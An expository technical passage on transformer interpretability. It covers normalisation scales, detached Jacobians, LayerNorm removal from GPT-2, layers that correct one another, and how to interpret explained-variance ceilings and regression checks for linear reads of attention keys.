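To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction loss on 25,600 tokens, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it made a substantial difference, and in some cases only a small fraction of the total effect remained. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

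An attention head's query matrix discards far more of the stream than the unembedding matrix does. For the 64-dimensional heads described earlier, it sends at least 704 of 768 dimensions to zero. An MLP that writes in those directions still rescales the query through normalisation, but virtual weights computed from the matrices assign this output no effect. A fitted regression can recover part of the effect if the average query isn't zero, because a larger normalisation scale shrinks that average predictably. It can't recover the rescaling of the part of the query that varies with the other layers' outputs.

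Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last MLP and the final normalisation, so their results don't show whether MLPs control attention heads in this way. Such control would be imprecise, because all heads in a layer receive the same scale.

### An exact linear map for one input

The frozen scale fixes one nonlinear step. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, fixes all of them at once. The method runs a model on one text, records three kinds of value and treats them as constants:

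1. In each normalisation, it keeps the recorded scale.
2. In each MLP, it keeps the nonlinear factor of the activation function. The Swish function, for instance, is x times sigmoid(x), so the method keeps sigmoid(x) and leaves the other x free.
3. In each head, it keeps the attention weights and leaves the values free.

Everything else in the model is a matrix multiplication, provided that its layers have no biases. The final stream vector y is then an exact sum over the input tokens,

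y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + …

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix computed for that text. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian contains the derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the detached version leaves out the derivatives of the recorded values.

In RMSNorm, making x slightly longer doesn't change x/RMS(x), so the derivative in the direction of x is zero. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by x therefore gives zero instead of the normalised vector. Freezing the scale at s = RMS(x) makes the Jacobian the identity matrix divided by s, and multiplying that by x gives x/s, the correct output.

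Golden tested the method on several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about one part in a million at ordinary numerical precision, whereas the ordinary Jacobian gave outputs far from the correct ones. A later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ at double precision, which is close to the computer's rounding error.

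This accuracy is compatible with an R² below 1 because a linear read uses the same map for every input, while the detached Jacobian has to be recomputed for each text and, as Golden notes, isn't accurate even for nearby inputs. For any nonzero vector x and any chosen output, some matrix maps one to the other, so the existence of a linear map for each input doesn't show how similar those maps are. The detached Jacobian is still informative because it comes from the model's own weights and recorded values.

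For a head directly after an MLP, the maps are very similar because each is A/s and only s changes. For a distant head, the maps also depend on the recorded attention weights and MLP activations, so correcting for s alone isn't enough.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

When Heimersheim froze every normalisation scale in GPT-2 small at its average value, the prediction loss either stayed far above 20 or became undefined, compared with about 3 normally. Disabling the normalisations a few at a time, with fine-tuning in between, let the model recover. This took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU.

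Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.900 on The Pile, a large text collection, compared with 2.850 for a model that was fine-tuned the same way but kept LayerNorm. He estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would increase the loss by about as much.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

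1. Fine-tune the model with LayerNorm on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data.
2. In the first layer's MLP normalisation, replace the scale with a constant equal to its current average over tokens. The mean subtraction, gain and bias stay, so the normalisation becomes linear.
3. Fine-tune for a fixed number of steps, then do the same for the MLP normalisation of the next layer, and continue through the network.
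4. Repeat this for the normalisation that feeds queries and keys, then for the one that feeds values. GPT-2 uses one normalisation for all three, but Baroni and colleagues split it so that they could remove each part separately.
5. Replace the scale in the final normalisation before the unembedding.

The training loss also included a penalty that pushes the scales of all tokens at the final normalisation towards a common value. An early version of the procedure without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but failed for larger models.

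| Model | Fine-tuning steps | OpenWebText loss with LayerNorm | OpenWebText loss without | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The models with LayerNorm in the middle column were fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The last column compares each model without LayerNorm to the original GPT-2 on text from The Pile, excluding sequences with tokens that don't appear in OpenWebText. A loss increase of 0.025 raises perplexity by about 2.5%, and an increase of 0.096 raises it by about 10%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

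The filter matters for GPT-2 XL, whose average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a very small number of sequences caused almost all of the increase. On those sequences, the model was extremely confident in wrong predictions.

Heimersheim's fine-tuning showed that a model of this kind can learn to do without a varying scale, but the original model had not learned to, and it stopped working when he froze all its scales. He infers from the small drop in performance after removal that the frozen scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, which goes further than the experiment supports. The 49% error in direct logit attribution also comes from an original model. The good performance of a version that has adapted to constant scales therefore doesn't justify freezing scales in GPT-2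 as released.

The adaptation is visible in the residual stream. After fine-tuning without LayerNorm, the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium has a length of roughly 300 to 500 in every layer and no longer stands out. Baroni and colleagues observed the same change in runs without the penalty. Fine-tuning therefore removed the division by scale and also much of the variation in scale.

Shorter first-token vectors had only a limited effect on attention. In the original GPT-2 Medium, 55.3% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45.3% in the version without LayerNorm. Normalisation divides out a vector's length before the head computes its key, so a long first-token vector can't get more attention just because it is long. The length does make the key hard to change, because anything an MLP adds to the vector is small compared with what's already there.

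### One attribution method improved and another did not

Removing LayerNorm reduced the error of direct logit attribution from 49% to 0%. With a constant scale, the error term contains 1/s − 1/s, so this result follows from the algebra. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm still in place left an error of 58%, which rules out fine-tuning as the reason for the improvement.

Baroni and colleagues expected a second method, attribution patching, to improve as well. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other and observe how the output changes. Repeating this for every activation is slow, so attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the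 activations together.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not improve this estimate, although normalisation is an obvious possible cause of its failures because its derivative in the direction of the stream is zero. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They patched the stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to work badly. Their measure of improvement in total error per layer averaged −0.026 when LayerNorm was removed, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

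The two results differ because the methods estimate effects along different paths. In direct logit attribution, the only nonlinear step between a component and the logits is the final normalisation, so making that step linear makes the whole path linear. Attribution patching also has to account for every later attention layer and MLP. Its error remained after normalisation became linear everywhere, so the softmaxes and the MLPs' nonlinear functions must be enough to produce an error of about that size by themselves.

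Despite the null result, normalisation may still contribute to the error in the original model. Errors from different steps can cancel, and the fine-tuned model may rely more on its other nonlinear steps than the original does. The experiment also covers only one task and one small model. It copies a whole stream vector, which is a large enough change that any estimate based on derivatives is likely to be poor.

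This suggests that the usefulness of correcting a linear read for the scale s depends on the distance between the MLP and the head. The path to an adjacent head's key resembles the path in direct logit attribution because it includes one normalisation and no other nonlinear step. Correcting for s on this path should leave only the contribution of the rest of the stream unexplained. The path to a distant head resembles the path in attribution patching, and correcting for s may improve the fit very little.

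### Confidence neurons after removal

Neurons that work by changing the normalisation scale should stop working when that scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Medium, where they identified the same three confidence neurons before and after removing LayerNorm. Fixing any of the three at its average activation raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. The effect was already weaker after ordinary fine-tuning, which they think may be due to their training settings.

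The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.034. The paper prints the original model's gap as 0.0019, but the correct figure is probably 0.019, because the reported confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the overconfidence is too large to be caused only by the loss of these neurons.

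These changes are the best evidence that GPT-2 uses a varying scale. They also show why average loss is a poor guide to what a linear read misses. Removing normalisation raised this model's loss on OpenWebText by only 0.025, yet a mechanism that adjusts its confidence stopped working.

### From final logits to queries and keys

Most of these measurements concern the final logits. The error formula also applies to keys if we replace the unembedding matrix with a head's key matrix, but the error may differ in size. A key depends on a stream vector from the middle of the network, where one MLP may supply a larger or smaller part of the total, and an attention score depends on the scales of two tokens.

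The removal procedure offers some indirect evidence about heads. Replacing the normalisation for queries, keys and values caused only small jumps in the loss, while replacing the one for MLPs caused the largest. This may be partly because the MLP normalisations were replaced first, before the penalty had made the scales more alike. Within attention, the value path was more fragile. Training most often became unstable while its normalisation was being removed. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the query and key normalisations from all layers at once, but they could never do this for values. This fits the earlier argument that a head's output is more sensitive to the scale of its values than to the scale of its queries and keys.

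A more direct test would regress keys on the preceding MLP's output in the models with and without LayerNorm. In the model without it, the CV of 1/s is zero, so the formula p/(1 + CV²) reduces to p, the MLP's own share of the variance. Fine-tuning may also change p, in which case a difference in R² would reflect both that change and the removal of LayerNorm.

Whether removal works for larger models is unknown. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a set of conference slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues for the same project, limits its claim to small models and lists models beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters. All GPT-2 models use LayerNorm and learned position vectors, while many newer models use RMSNorm and rotate their queries and keys.

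### Layers that correct one another

Layers between an MLP and a distant attention head can also remove part of what the MLP wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They added each layer's attention and MLP outputs to get its total contribution to the stream, then computed the cosine similarity between different layers' contributions on about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

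In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two adjacent contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. This opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and began to appear at 21%, so models learn it.

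MLPs appear to do most of the correcting. Each MLP's output tends to oppose the outputs of the previous MLP and of the attention layer just before it, while attention outputs tend to agree with one another. The order of layers matters for a linear read because the attention layer directly after an MLP reads that MLP's output before the next MLP can cancel any of it, while a head one layer later reads what remains.

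Patrawala and colleagues then scaled the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's output opposed this contribution more strongly as it grew, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead. The second layer is therefore responding to the first, and the negative similarity isn't just a side effect of a common cause.

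The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues used the second layer's Jacobian to split the first layer's contribution into directions, then looked at the fifty largest components, which account for a little over 15% of its variance. Where correction was present, the second layer's responses clustered around −1, which cancels an addition completely, and 0.5, which adds half as much again. For adjacent layers without correction, most responses were close to zero.

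A regression can learn a correction that is always the same. If the next layer cancels 30% of a certain direction on every token, the best linear read for a later head multiplies that direction by 0.7 and loses no accuracy. The linear read loses accuracy if the amount cancelled varies with context, as Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest it does. They found corrections more often on numbers, dates and punctuation than on common English words, and each token had about one more correction for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. A direct-effect calculation leaves out corrections and will overstate how much of an MLP's output reaches a distant head.

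Normalisation could plausibly cause this behaviour. A layer that reads a normalised stream receives no information about the stream's length, so it may write too much, and the next layer would then have to undo the excess. Patrawala and colleagues tested this idea by comparing related models that apply normalisation in different places. Gemma 1 normalises only the input of each layer. Gemma 2 also normalises the output, which should make the stream's length more predictable and so reduce the correction, but the correction was more pronounced in Gemma 2.

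OLMo 2 is a stronger test. Patrawala and colleagues say it replaced input normalisation with output normalisation, which agrees with the formula in *LayerRoPE*. Its layers can therefore detect the length of the stream, except where queries and keys are normalised, yet they still correct one another strongly. The selectivity of these corrections also counts against the explanation, because a layer that had only written too much would need to be scaled back evenly. These comparisons aren't controlled experiments, since the models also differ in their data and training, and all of them use normalisation somewhere.

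Input normalisation is also not enough to produce corrections. GPT-2 normalises the input of every layer but shows no pattern of corrections, and neither do Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero, may be the reason. Because Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, which lack this pattern, their results can't show how normalisation and correction interact in models such as Llama 3, where a later head may miss part of an MLP's output because another layer has cancelled it.

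## How to interpret an explained-variance ceiling

If a linear read of an MLP's output m reaches an R² of 0.6 on a later head's keys, it leaves 0.4 of their variance unexplained. Some of this variance may depend on m nonlinearly, and a more flexible predictor could still recover this nonlinear part from m. The rest, the missing part, is variance that no function of m could predict.

### The nonlinear part and the missing part

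For squared error, the best possible prediction of a key from m is the average key over all tokens that share the same m. Let R²_best be the R² of this average and R²_lin the highest R² of any linear map. Then

1 − R²_lin = (R²_best − R²_lin) + (1 − R²_best)

The first bracket is the nonlinear part and the second is the missing part.

In one case from the algebra, a Gaussian output along one direction dominates the stream. The linear R² is then 0.64, and the whole shortfall comes from a nonlinear dependence on m. In another, the scale varies independently of m and the rest of the stream contributes nothing, so the whole shortfall comes from information that m doesn't contain.

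Nobody knows the true average for a real model, so researchers would have to approximate it with a flexible predictor such as a small neural network. If the network reaches 0.7 on held-out tokens, at least 0.1 of the 0.4 that the linear map leaves unexplained is nonlinear, and at most 0.3 is due to missing information. If the network does no better than the linear map, we learn little, because it may have had too few training tokens or an unsuitable design.

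In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) made a related split of the error that sparse autoencoders leave when they reconstruct activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original vector to the error had an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder, and they called the remainder nonlinear error. The original vector is the autoencoder's only input, so none of this error comes from missing inputs. A head's key depends on the rest of the stream, r, and the scale, s, as well as the MLP's output, so the variance that a linear read leaves unexplained can come from both nonlinearity and missing inputs.

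Engels and colleagues also tested whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in more than how they are calculated. They trained new autoencoders on each kind of error. Those trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and learned features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that its structure is different. Yet each kind of error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error was no less important to the model.

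### Why the missing part is hard to pin down

The MLP computes m from the rest of the stream, so tokens with different streams usually have different values of m. If no two prompts produced the same m, each average in the definition of R²_best would cover a single key, so R²_best would be 1 and the missing part would be zero.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a result of this kind for the model's final vector at a prompt's last token. They show that two different prompts have zero probability of sharing this vector in a transformer that has smooth activation functions such as GELU, starts from random weights and is trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several trained models and found no two identical vectors in any layer.

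The theorem is about the state of the stream and doesn't cover the output of one MLP. A ReLU MLP writes the same constant on every token that activates none of its hidden units. Two tokens whose streams differ only in length also share the same m, as in the four-coordinate example. But streams that point in exactly the same direction are probably rare in real text, so m may well differ between almost all prompts. In that case even the scale s is in principle a function of m, because a decoder could work out the prompt from m, run the model on it and record s.

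Such a decoder would have to be extremely sensitive to small differences in its input. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-token vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart. A decoder would give nearly the same output for both unless its output changed very steeply with its input.

The amount recovered also depends on the decoding algorithm and how much computation it uses. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts using GPT-2 Small's weights and its last-layer vectors at all ten positions. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model produces the recorded vector, then tests the real tokens nearest to that embedding. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, although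 the vectors held the same information in both settings. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the search method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

Earlier research on probes ran into the same difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assume that a model never gives two words in context the same vector. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A fitted probe gives only a lower bound on that amount, so they recommend using the strongest probe available. They also ask whether probing is well founded when the theoretical answer is known in advance.

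They suggested measuring how much a vector adds to a simpler source, such as the word's identity. For part of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than such a control in only five of eleven languages. A linear read of m needs a similar control, because both m and the key depend on the current token. If the average key for each token type already has an R² of 0.55, a read with an R² of 0.6 may capture little beyond the token's identity.

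### Information that a given class of predictors can use

Since the limit for all possible functions may be 1, a ceiling below 1 is only meaningful for a stated class of predictors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Let V be a class of predictors, each of which turns an input X into a probability distribution over a target Y. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average negative log-probability that any member of V reaches when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any member reaches without it. The usable information, or V-information, is

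I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y. If V contains only Gaussian predictions with a fixed spread and a mean that is linear in X, then up to a choice of units

I_V(X → Y) = R² × (total variance of Y)

The R² of a linear read is therefore the information in the MLP's output m that a linear map can use, divided by the key's variance. Allowing a larger class of functions that includes the linear maps cannot lower the best R², and may raise it, so a ceiling for linear maps does not limit networks with hidden layers.

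Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of it. Decryption creates usable information without adding mutual information. Dividing a vector by its length can do the same. In the case where the MLP dominates the stream, dividing m by its length raises the linear R² from 0.64 to 1, even though the length is a function of m and so adds no information.

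A conditional version measures how much one input adds to a prediction made from another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information about Y that is usable in Z beyond a variable W. For linear regression, this corresponds to the R² with both Z and W as inputs minus the R² with W alone. If W is the previous layer's keys and Z is the MLP's output, the difference is how much the MLP's output improves the prediction of Y over using those keys alone.

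The choice of V, the class of predictors, depends on the question. For a linear read, V contains linear maps. Under the architectural bottleneck principle of Pimentel and colleagues, V would contain the functions that an attention head can compute. The claim "The MLP's output explains at most 60% of the keys" is therefore incomplete without the class of predictors, the exact input and target, and the text used.

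### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also report ceilings on explained variance, but theirs come from noise. A neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound, and even a perfect model of how the neuron responds to sound can't predict those differences.

Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, measured this noise with repeated trials. They played 60-second sequences of random chords to anaesthetised mice and rats, 10 or 20 times each, while recording from the auditory cortex. Averaging N responses leaves the part common to all of them (the signal) unchanged and divides the variance of independent noise by N. The signal's variance is therefore

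P_signal = (N × P_average − P_single)/(N − 1)

P_average is the variance over time of the response averaged across trials, and P_single is the mean variance of the single-trial responses. With 20 trials, a P_single of 1 and a P_average of 0.24, the signal's variance is (20 × 0.24 − 1)/19, or 0.2. A perfect model would have an R² of 0.2 on single-trial responses, so a model with an R² of 0.1 would explain half of the predictable variance.

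Sahani and Linden fitted models that predict a neuron's response as a linear function of the sound's spectrogram. They took the fit on training data as an upper estimate and the fit on held-out data as a lower one, then extrapolated both to zero noise. Linear models accounted for 18% to 40% of the signal on average. Passing their output through a fitted nonlinear curve added only about 3 percentage points.

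This method gives a transformer a noise ceiling of 1. With dropout switched off, the model computes the same activations for the same text every time, apart from rounding, so the noise variance is zero. Any variance that a linear read leaves unexplained comes from either structure that linear maps can't express or input that the regression didn't receive. Calling it noise would wrongly imply that it can't be reduced.

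Even in animal recordings, part of the noise may come from inputs the model lacks. Sahani and Linden note that the variability may reflect meaningful changes in an animal's internal state, but they have to treat it as noise because their model's only input is the sound. For a read of m, the unobserved state is the rest of the stream, r, which a researcher can record. A researcher could also imitate repeated trials by inserting the same m into the streams of many tokens and measuring how much the key varies. But this would break the natural correlation between m and r, so the measured variation wouldn't match the part that m leaves unexplained in ordinary text.

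A regression score can be hard to interpret even when there is no noise. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used linear regression to predict a target image network's activations from those of each of six candidate networks. All the networks were deterministic, and one candidate always had the same architecture as the target. Yet for several layers in three of the targets, a candidate with a different architecture had the highest median score. A researcher relying on these scores could wrongly conclude that ResNet18, a purely feedforward network, has recurrent connections.

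Some neuroscientists instead set the ceiling by how well one subject's recordings predict another's. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues warn in *Representation biases* (2025) that this can mislead, because two systems may represent the same feature in incompatible ways. In their experiments, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easier tasks. The same objection would apply to a ceiling set by comparing a language model with a second copy trained from a different random initialization.

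### Why R² is not a share of use

R² depends on how the MLP's contribution correlates with everything else. Let a be what m contributes to one coordinate of the head's key and b what r contributes, with the scale held constant. Suppose that both have variance 1, that their correlation is ρ, and that m helps to predict b only through a. The covariance of a with the total is 1 + ρ, and the variance of the total is 2 + 2ρ. The R² from m alone is therefore

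R² = (1 + ρ)²/(2 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2

| Correlation ρ | R² from m alone | Fitted slope on a | Variance of a + b | Variance with a held at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1 |

In all three rows, the MLP contributes as much as the rest of the stream, and the head applies a weight of 1. Only the correlation differs between rows, yet R² varies fourfold. The covariance share used for splitting scores is 0.5 in every row.

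Negative correlations are plausible in real models, since later layers often cancel part of what an earlier one wrote. With ρ = −0.6, m has an R² of only 0.2, but holding its contribution constant would raise the variance of the head's input from 0.8 to 1. R² can also overstate how much the head uses m. If the head's key matrix maps m to zero while m has a correlation of 0.9 with what r contributes, the R² is 0.81 even though the head uses none of m.

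How much variance a feature explains is also a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and read both from its last hidden layer in the same way, but the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. A linear read with an R² of 0.95 could therefore miss the hard feature entirely, and with it half of what the network does. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of the imbalance came from the order of learning.

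### Four regressions that locate the gap

In a plain pre-norm model, a researcher who has recorded m, the head's whole input stream x = m + r, and the true scale s can find where a gap comes from by predicting the same keys from four inputs. The keys are taken before position rotation.

| Input | As recorded | Divided by the true scale |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's output alone | R²(m) | R²(m/s) |
| Head's whole input stream | R²(x) | R²(x/s) |

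The key equals Ax/s plus a constant, so R²(x/s) must be 1 apart from rounding. A lower value means there is a mistake in the set-up. The researcher may have recorded the stream at the wrong point, used keys taken after rotation, overlooked a separate normalisation of the keys, or fitted the map on too few tokens.

The differences between the four figures have distinct meanings:

- 1 − R²(x) is the variance that a fixed linear map loses because it can't follow the scale, even when it receives the whole stream.
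- 1 − R²(m/s) is the variance that comes from the rest of the stream and that m/s does not predict linearly.
- R²(m/s) − R²(m) is the change from correcting the MLP's output for the scale.
- R²(x) − R²(m) is the change from adding the rest of the stream without any correction for the scale.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that m supplies half of the variance of A(m + r), that its contribution is uncorrelated with r's, and that the scale varies independently of both with a CV of 1/s of 0.5. By the scale formula from the algebra, the results are

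| Input | As recorded | Divided by the true scale |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's output alone | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Head's whole input stream | 0.8 | 1 |

The linear read of m leaves 0.6 of the variance unexplained. Correcting for the scale first explains 0.1 of the variance, and then adding the rest of the stream explains the other 0.5. In the reverse order, the rest of the stream explains 0.4 and the scale 0.2. The share due to normalisation is therefore 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the order, and a fair report gives both. Under these assumptions, the explained variance without the scale correction is 0.8 times the explained variance with it, both for m alone and for the full stream. If the two ratios differ in a real model, the assumptions don't hold.

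Some of these differences can be negative. When m is small, both m and the key depend almost entirely on the direction of the stream. Suppose m is proportional to the part of the direction that the head reads. Then R²(m) is close to 1, while dividing m by s adds variation in length that the key doesn't have. With a CV of 0.5, R²(m/s) would be about 0.8, so correcting for the scale would make the fit worse even though the head does divide by s.

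A researcher can avoid negative differences by giving the larger regression both inputs, for example m and m/s. Its R² on the full population then can't be lower than that of m alone. The increase still doesn't measure information that was present in m, because the model computes s from the whole stream, so s carries information about r.

The same four fits work for a distant head if x and s are the stream and scale at that head's input. R²(x/s) is still 1, but 1 − R²(m/s) now also includes whatever the layers in between computed nonlinearly from m. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, s is constant, so dividing by it doesn't change R² and the two columns should agree.

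### Statistical traps

Even if the target is random, a regression with p inputs and n tokens has an expected R² of about p/(n − 1) on its training data. With 768 inputs and 5,000 tokens, this is about 0.15, and the same regression would have an R² of about −0.18 on new tokens. Overfitting also affects a regression on a predictable target. If the best linear read has a true R² of 0.6, fitting it on 5,000 tokens gives about 0.66 on the training data and 0.53 on held-out data. With 100,000 tokens, both figures are within 0.005 of 0.6.

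The ceiling estimated from held-out data is too low when tokens are scarce, so Sahani and Linden treat it as a lower estimate. Engels and colleagues used 150,000 training tokens for vectors with fewer than 5,000 coordinates, which keeps the error small. But they chose training and test tokens at random from the same 300 passages. Tokens from one passage resemble each other, so holding out whole passages would be a stricter test.

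The penalty in ridge regression reduces overfitting, but it also lowers R² when the relation is exactly linear. Shrinking a correct coefficient to half its size lowers R² from 1 to 0.75, and shrinking it to a tenth lowers R² to 0.19. The effect is strongest in directions where the input varies little. The same penalty also affects m and m/s differently because they are in different units, so it should be chosen separately for each input by cross-validation. The fit from x/s is again a useful check, since any shortfall in its R² that disappears when the penalty is removed is due to shrinkage.

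A pooled R² adds up squared errors over all coordinates, so a few high-variance coordinates can dominate it. Suppose one of a key's 64 coordinates has a variance of 100 and the others each have a variance of 1. A read that predicts only the high-variance coordinate, and does so perfectly, has a pooled R² of 0.61 but an average R² per coordinate of 0.016.

Such imbalances occur in the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variance is effectively spread over. At one set of token positions it was 1.0 in a Qwen model and 1.5 in a Llama model, although their streams have thousands of coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the ratios to 39 and 89. He recommends this rescaling, with standard deviations taken from similar positions and without the tokens that attract attention regardless of content.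 The first token of a text is usually one of these. If one token in 512 is a first token and its key lies ten times as far from the mean as a typical key, a predictor that only recognises first tokens has an R² of 0.16.

Some of a key's variance also has no effect on attention. A shift common to all of a query's scores cancels in the softmax, and any part of a key perpendicular to every query the head produces never enters a score. Suppose a key has two coordinates with equal variance and the head's queries always point along the first. A read that predicts only the first coordinate predicts every score correctly, while one that predicts only the second explains none of the variation in scores, yet both have an R² of 0.5 on the keys. A researcher interested in attention should therefore multiply the predicted keys by the recorded queries, subtract each query's mean score and compute R² on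 the result.

### Checking a fit by intervention

Even a correctly measured R² describes only how m and the keys vary together in ordinary text, not what would happen to the head if m were different. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the same point about probes. A probe for part of speech may instead detect word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

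*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The features that aligned best with the probe's weights were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's answers. The researchers found more of the influential features when they also considered how strongly each feature was active, but they still had to alter features and observe the model to tell which ones influenced its answers.

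The fitting method can make this problem worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted without a penalty favour features that fail when researchers intervene on them. One of its tests uses the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found a direction in this model that encodes birth year and changes its output, so if a probe's direction fails to change the predicted decade, the probe is at fault. With the test's 8,000 prompts, a regression without a penalty on all 4,096 vector coordinates would fit about half of the variance of a random target. A penalty may therefore lower R² but give a more useful direction, and the best settings for estimating a ceiling need not be the best for choosing what to change.

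For an MLP and an adjacent head, one can replace m with its average, recompute the scale and record how the head's key changes. This change measures how the head depends on m, including through the rescaling of everything else. In the table of correlated contributions, that dependence would be the same in all three cases, apart from any change in scale.

Another intervention tests whether the unexplained variance matters. The researcher replaces the head's keys with the linear read's predictions, runs the rest of the model and compares the loss with the losses for the true keys and for average keys. Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the true keys, 3.20 with average keys and 3.02 with the predicted keys. The linear read then recovers 90% of the keys' contribution to the model's predictions on that text, whatever its R².

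Interventions also have weaknesses. Replacing m with its average may produce a residual stream that never occurs in real text, and other heads may compensate for a damaged one. Using the value of m from a similar token instead keeps the stream closer to normal. Recording the head's attention weights as well as the final loss shows whether compensation has hidden an effect.
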